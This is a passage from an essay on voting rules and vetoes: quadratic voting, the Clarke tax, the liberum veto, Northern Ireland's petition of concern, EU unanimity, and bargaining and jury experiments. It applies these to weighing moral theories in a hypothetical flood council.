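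Under quadratic voting, the budget a voter uses on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast, so one vote uses 1 unit, two use 4 and three use 9. If every extra vote is equally likely to matter, someone who cares twice as much about one issue as another will cast about twice as many votes on it. But the rule can reward splitting one voter into several. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, utilitarianism has 60% credence and deontology 40%, and each gets a budget proportional to its credence. Utilitarianism wins with √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes to deontology's √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Dividing deontology into two identical theories with 20% credence each raises its total to 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89, so deontology wins. A person could gain the same advantage by registering under two names. For theories, Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the problem by giving each an equal budget and weighting its votes by credence afterwards.

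In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a more direct remedy, in which anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the loss this causes everyone else. Suppose the weighted scores in the flood example were gains and losses in millions of dollars for three groups of residents. P would be worth $5.44 million to the groups other than Liberty's supporters, and Q would be worth $3.08 million to them. If Liberty's supporters exaggerated enough to get Q, they would pay the difference of $2.36 million. But moving from P to Q is worth only $1.92 million to them, so they would do better to tell the truth. If the dam would cost them $2.64 million instead of $2.16 million, Q would be worth $2.40 million more to them than P, and they would be better off getting Q and paying the tax.

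Revenue from the tax can't go to the other groups in a way that lets them profit from provoking it. The tax also measures an objection by how much people would pay, which depends on their wealth. A poor family facing eviction may be unable to pay enough to show how much it would lose.

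## Evidence from legislatures and experiments

Legislatures have given vetoes to individuals, parties and governments, and some holders have demanded payment for their consent or sold their vetoes to outsiders. Three cases give an idea of how often a veto protected a minority and how often it merely stopped business. These cases can't show what the same legislature would have done under majority rule, but in laboratory experiments researchers can change only the voting rule.

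### The liberum veto

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any member of the Sejm, the nobility's parliament, could shout "I do not allow!" to end a session and nullify everything it had already passed. The justification was that all noblemen were equal, so every measure needed unanimous consent.

Historians usually credit Władysław Siciński with the first use of the liberum veto in the Polish Sejm, in 1652, when he refused to let a session run past its time limit. In 1669 a veto ended a session early, and in 1688 one ended a session before the deputies had elected a speaker. The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of those sessions passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributed 32 of the failures, about a fifth of all sessions, to the veto. Failures became more frequent late in the period. Under Augustus II, who died in 1733, ten of 18 sessions failed.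 Under his son Augustus III, who reigned until 1763, only one session passed any laws.

Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline, especially in the eighteenth century, when foreign powers bribed deputies to paralyse the Sejm. Others put more of the blame on the bribery, or on rivalries between great landowners who used deputies as their agents. The deputies' motives are hard to establish. Some historians have speculated that Siciński acted on orders from the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł, but Henryk Wisner found no evidence for this.

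The effects of the veto are difficult to separate from those of bribery because the veto made bribery cheap. An ambassador who wanted to stop a reform needed only one deputy under the liberum veto, rather than the dozens he would have needed under majority rule. If each of the lower chamber's roughly 170 members had an independent 1% chance of being willing to take a bribe, the chance that at least one would be willing was 82%.

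Foreign governments evidently thought the veto was worth keeping. The Sejm restricted it in 1764 but, under Russian pressure, confirmed it in 1768 as part of the country's fundamental law. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished it. Reformers had to suspend the veto before they could restrict or abolish it, and the sessions of 1764 and 1791 both met as confederations, which decided by majority and did not allow the veto.

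The veto gave some protection, since it let provincial nobles resist a king who had won over most of the Sejm. But it gave none to peasants and townspeople, who made up about nine tenths of the population. A deputy who vetoed one tax also cancelled everything else the session had agreed. If the flood council worked this way, Liberty's objection to P, the compulsory relocation, would also cancel the school budget and the road repairs. A veto that removed only the option objected to would have done much less harm.

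### The petition of concern

Northern Ireland's Assembly, created under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, gives its veto to groups. Members register as unionist, nationalist or "other". If 30 members sign a petition of concern against a measure, the measure needs cross-community support. Cross-community support is either a majority overall and within both the unionist and nationalist camps, or 60% overall with at least 40% of each camp. Members registered as "other" count only towards the overall total.

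Members lodged about 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016, most of them from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). There were fewer disputes than petitions, because members often petitioned separately against several amendments to one bill. The DUP held 38 of the 108 seats and could petition alone. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had 29 seats and needed one more signature.

The petitions covered many issues besides relations between the two communities. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. Earlier that year Sinn Féin and the Social Democratic and Labour Party had used a petition to stop welfare cuts. Other petitions protected ministers from motions criticising their conduct.

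Whether these vetoes protected a minority depends on which minority is meant. The welfare petition arguably protected poor people in both communities. The marriage petition protected the moral views of many unionists, but it denied a right to gay couples, a smaller minority with no veto. The petitions on behalf of ministers are the clearest case of obstruction, since a minister's conduct in office is not a threat to a community. The welfare and marriage vetoes only delayed change. The British parliament legislated on welfare later in 2015, and in 2019 it passed an act under which same-sex marriage became legal in January 2020.

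In the *New Decade, New Approach* deal of 2020, the parties agreed to restrict the petition, and an act of February 2022 put the changes into law. A petition now needs signatures from at least two parties, and its signatories must confirm it after a 14-day reflection period. Members can't use it against a bill's second stage, when they debate the bill's general principles, or to protect a colleague from sanctions for misconduct.

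It is hard to tell how much difference the reform has made, because the Assembly had already shrunk to 90 seats in 2017 and no party since then has had the 30 members needed to petition alone. The largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party also have a stronger veto, since each can bring down the government by withdrawing from its leadership. Restricting the petition therefore does little to prevent paralysis. Sinn Féin withdrew in 2017 and the DUP in 2022, leaving Northern Ireland without a functioning government for about five of the seven years to February 2024.

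### Unanimity among European governments

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states take most decisions by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the states with 65% of the population. Taxation, most foreign policy and the admission of new members still require unanimity, as do many decisions of the European Council, where heads of government meet. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) observes that many international organisations could not exist without some kind of veto, because their members are sovereign and agreements are hard to enforce.

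Many of the best-known recent disputes have been between Hungary and the other governments over Ukraine:

| Date | Measure Hungary opposed | How the others proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | An €18 billion loan to Ukraine | They prepared to lend without Hungary, which gave way within days as part of a wider deal on EU funds |
| December 2023 | Opening membership talks with Ukraine | The Hungarian prime minister left the room while the other leaders agreed |
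| December 2023 | €50 billion in aid to Ukraine | They waited until Hungary agreed in February 2024 |
| December 2025 | A long-term freeze on Russian state assets | They used an emergency power that needs only a qualified majority |

Also in December 2025, the leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would not have to share the cost.

Exempting a government that objects helps distinguish protection from obstruction. A government that refuses to let others spend its taxpayers' money is protecting its own citizens, and an exemption removes that complaint. If it still objects, it must want something else, such as a different policy for everyone or a concession on another matter. Such an objection can be legitimate. Hungary, for example, could reasonably claim that admitting Ukraine to the EU would affect it even if it paid nothing.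 But in the 2022 deal, where the loan was part of a bargain over Hungary's own funding, Hungary seems to have acted much like the landowner who holds out for a higher price.

The EU also has a formal way for a government to object to a decision without blocking it, called constructive abstention. Under the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, a government may abstain from a foreign policy decision and decline to apply it, while accepting that the decision binds the EU. This works only if the government is willing to stand aside, as Cyprus was in 2008 when the EU sent a mission to Kosovo.

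These are only the visible disputes. A list of blocked decisions omits proposals that governments abandon because they expect a veto, or improve to avoid one.

### Delay when people divide money

Buchanan and Tullock claimed that reaching agreement takes more time and effort as more people have to agree. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 48 students at Oxford, who had to agree in groups of three on how to divide £20. Each student proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and a computer then chose which proposal would count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half of the students needed two votes out of three to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. Each student played 15 times with changing partners.

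In theory, a proposer under majority rule should keep 70%, give 30% to one partner, and give the other nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer should keep 40% and give each partner 30%. Either proposal should pass at once, because a partner who refuses can expect only a third of a sum that has shrunk to 90%.

| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| First-round proposals that passed | 87% | 70% |
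| Offers at the predicted level of about 30% that the recipient rejected | 48% | 64% |
| Proposals in the last ten games that gave one member nothing | over 75% | almost none |

Unanimity therefore caused delay both by requiring an extra vote and by making people more willing to reject low offers. Miller and Vanberg suggest that someone who rejects an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next round, a risk that a veto removes. People accepted about 90% of offers above 31% under either rule. The overall difference in passage rates was statistically significant at the 5% level, but Miller and Vanberg warn that their test may overstate its significance because the same people voted repeatedly.

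If every round failed as often as the first, delay would leave groups an average of about £19.71 to divide under majority rule and £19.18 under unanimity. The veto would therefore cost a group 53p out of £20, while almost guaranteeing each member about 30% of the money. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would narrowly prefer majority rule, but anyone who strongly wanted to avoid getting nothing would prefer unanimity.

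At first, about half of the proposals under majority rule were equal three-way splits. In the last ten games the share stayed below 15%, because proposers learned they could leave someone out. Equal splits lasted only where each member had a veto. But the worst outcome for anyone was to receive nothing, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a majority can impose a real loss, as it can with the relocation.

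A veto held by only one person mainly benefited that person, whereas giving everyone a veto tended to equalise the shares. In an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, which Miller and Vanberg discuss, a single member of a group of three could block any agreement. That member received a larger share, and the group took longer to agree.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that larger groups took longer to agree under either rule, with proposals failing more often. Unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups. They had expected its effect to be stronger in larger groups, but it was not. This result is mildly reassuring about adding veto-holders, but the experiment concerned money, which people can divide however they like. When the options are fixed, as they are for the council, nobody can win over an extra objector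 by offering a larger share.

Discussion doesn't remove the delay either. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, the players could talk before anyone made a proposal, but each second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without one. If it did, they received fixed amounts totalling less than the sum available. The players talked longer under unanimity.

Delay can also be the right choice. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes a theoretical result by Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo, who showed that a majority may agree too early when the sum to be divided is about to grow. Suppose three people can divide £20 now or £25 in one final round, and each expects a third of the later sum, or £8.33. Under majority rule, today's proposer can pay one partner £8.33, keep £11.67 and leave the third person with nothing, so the two agree at once and the group loses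 £5. Under unanimity, she would have to pay both partners £8.33 and would keep only £3.33, less than she expects from the final round, so she waits.

### Unanimous juries

In the bargaining games, players divide benefits. Jurors instead all want a correct verdict but have different evidence. Requiring a unanimous vote to convict gives each juror a veto, which is meant to protect innocent defendants, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that it can make them more likely to be convicted if jurors vote strategically.

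Suppose that conviction requires a unanimous vote of nine jurors, that the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and that each juror privately receives a clue that is correct 70% of the time. If one juror's clue points to innocence, her vote matters only when the other eight all vote to convict. If those eight vote according to their clues, all eight clues point to guilt. Together with hers, they make guilt about 376 times as likely as innocence, so she should vote to convict despite her own clue.

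But if everyone reasoned this way, the votes would contain no information. In equilibrium, jurors whose clues point to innocence vote to convict just often enough that none of them would do better by changing her vote. With nine jurors, they do so 77% of the time. The next table gives the resulting error rates for jurors who consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad. Under majority rule, jurors vote honestly, and both kinds of error are equally common.

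| Jurors | Innocent convicted, unanimity | Guilty acquitted, unanimity | Either error, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| 9 | 20% | 48% | 10% |
| 15 | 21% | 48% | 5% |

Three-person juries convict fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, but nine-person juries convict twice as many. As juries grow, the share of innocent defendants convicted under unanimity keeps rising towards about 23%, while juries under majority rule become steadily more accurate.

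*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the model with groups of three and six. In place of evidence about a crime, each subject saw a coloured ball from one of two jars, then voted on which jar it came from. Under unanimity, subjects whose ball pointed to "innocence" voted to "convict" about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The model predicts 31% and 65%. Subjects voted strategically, but in the larger groups they did so less than the model predicts. As a result, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, contrary to the model's prediction.

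*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt, also found less strategic voting than the model predicts. This matters for defendants because the veto protects the innocent only to the extent that jurors use it. If all nine jurors voted honestly under unanimity, they would convict an innocent defendant about twice in 100,000 trials, but they would also acquit 96% of the guilty.

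Real jurors also talk before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues that the model's results depend on leaving out discussion and mistrials. Jurors with very similar standards of proof can share their evidence. If a split vote leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, they can also vote honestly, though the court may have to try the case several times. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found in the laboratory that discussion greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. Unanimity can even make discussion more honest. When subjects had a moral bias towards one outcome and could exchange messages, they were more truthful and more likely to reach the best decision under unanimity than under majority rule, which made it easier to leave the responsibility to others.

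### A majority vote with a veto option

Under plain unanimity, a person with a mild doubt can only consent or block. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe propose a rule under which members may consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. The United Nations Security Council has a rule of this type. A resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. In the Council's early years, its members argued at length about whether a permanent member could dissent without vetoing.

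Bouton and colleagues illustrate the advantage with three people considering a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each receives a clue that is correct two thirds of the time, so they should adopt the reform if at least two clues are favourable. With the third option, people with unfavourable clues dissent without vetoing, and the group always makes the right decision given its clues. Under plain unanimity, a person with an unfavourable clue consents only about 32% of the time, so the reform passes only that often when exactly two clues are favourable, which happens in a third of cases.

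Bouton and colleagues say that unanimity leads to the right decision about 88% of the time, but the equilibrium gives 73% by their own definition. The group's decision has a 65% chance of matching the truth under unanimity and a 74% chance with the third option, and the 88% seems to be the ratio of these two figures. The third option is better on either measure.

The model also includes people whose private interests make them oppose the reform whatever its merits. They always use the veto under both rules, so the third option protects them just as well but does not reduce obstruction.

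In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), groups of nine at the University of Bonn tried to identify a jar from the colour of single balls. Each of the 48 sessions had 18 people and lasted 50 rounds. Everyone in a group earned more if the group chose correctly. "Red" was the status quo, so one veto was enough to impose it.

In the first setting, balls of either colour were equally informative. In the second, the Blue jar was 99% blue and the Red jar was only 30% red. One red ball was then decisive, since it was 30 times as likely to come from the Red jar, while eight blue balls together were only 16 times as likely to come from the Blue jar. The groups made the following share of mistakes in the second half of the sessions:

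| Rule | Equally informative balls | One red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with a veto option | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Plain unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

The veto option performed well in both settings because people used it differently in each. In the first setting, vetoes made up less than 2% of the votes, and groups behaved almost as they did under simple majority. Under plain unanimity, people with a red ball blocked 47% of the time, twice as often as the model predicts. When there were five blue balls and four red ones, Blue was the right choice, but groups under unanimity chose it only about 4% of the time. In the second setting, the difference between unanimity and the veto option was not statistically significant, while simple majority did much worse.

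These results favour making dissent and veto separate choices when people share a goal. They do not show how well the rule protects a minority, because everyone in the experiment had the same things to lose. The storable-vote experiments by Casella and colleagues come closer to testing this because they included fixed minorities with opposed interests, but they tested extra votes rather than vetoes.

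### From committees to moral theories

A person who decides by consulting moral theories can be influenced, even though the theories themselves can't be bribed. If every theory had an absolute veto, a developer's rival could stop the dam without arguing against Welfare. He would only have to persuade the council to give some credence to one theory that condemns the dam, much as an ambassador in Warsaw had to find only one willing deputy.

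Northern Ireland's two-party requirement would work badly for the council, which could satisfy it by counting Liberty as two theories. Limits on what can be vetoed don't have this problem.

The EU's practice of exempting governments also has no real counterpart in the council's case. If the council exempted unwilling families from P, P would be much more like Q, the voluntary buy-outs.

Moral theories also don't respond to a veto by bargaining harder, as the Oxford students did, so the 17-point gap in passage rates doesn't show how long a person with three theories would deliberate. That person can still tire, and a flood may arrive before she finishes. The jury model doesn't apply to theories, because their verdicts don't depend on one another. It would apply if the council asked nine ethicists whether forced relocation is wrong and gave each a veto, since some might then suppress their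 doubts.

Separating dissent from a veto carries over most directly, because it depends on what people can express and not only on their motives. Suppose a theory vetoes an option that scores −5 or worse, dissents from one with a milder negative score and consents to one with a positive score. An option passes if theories with more than half of the credence consent and none vetoes. Liberty vetoes P and R, the compulsory levy, and Welfare vetoes S, the abolition of compulsory purchase. No theory vetoes N, leaving things as they are, but none consents to it either. Q passes because theories with 76% of the credence consent and Liberty dissents without vetoing it. Under plain unanimity, Liberty's dissent would have blocked Q.

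In the storm case, where there is no time for the buy-outs, no option passes. When that happens, a legislature would normally keep the existing arrangement, but the council's existing arrangement is N, which Priority now vetoes.
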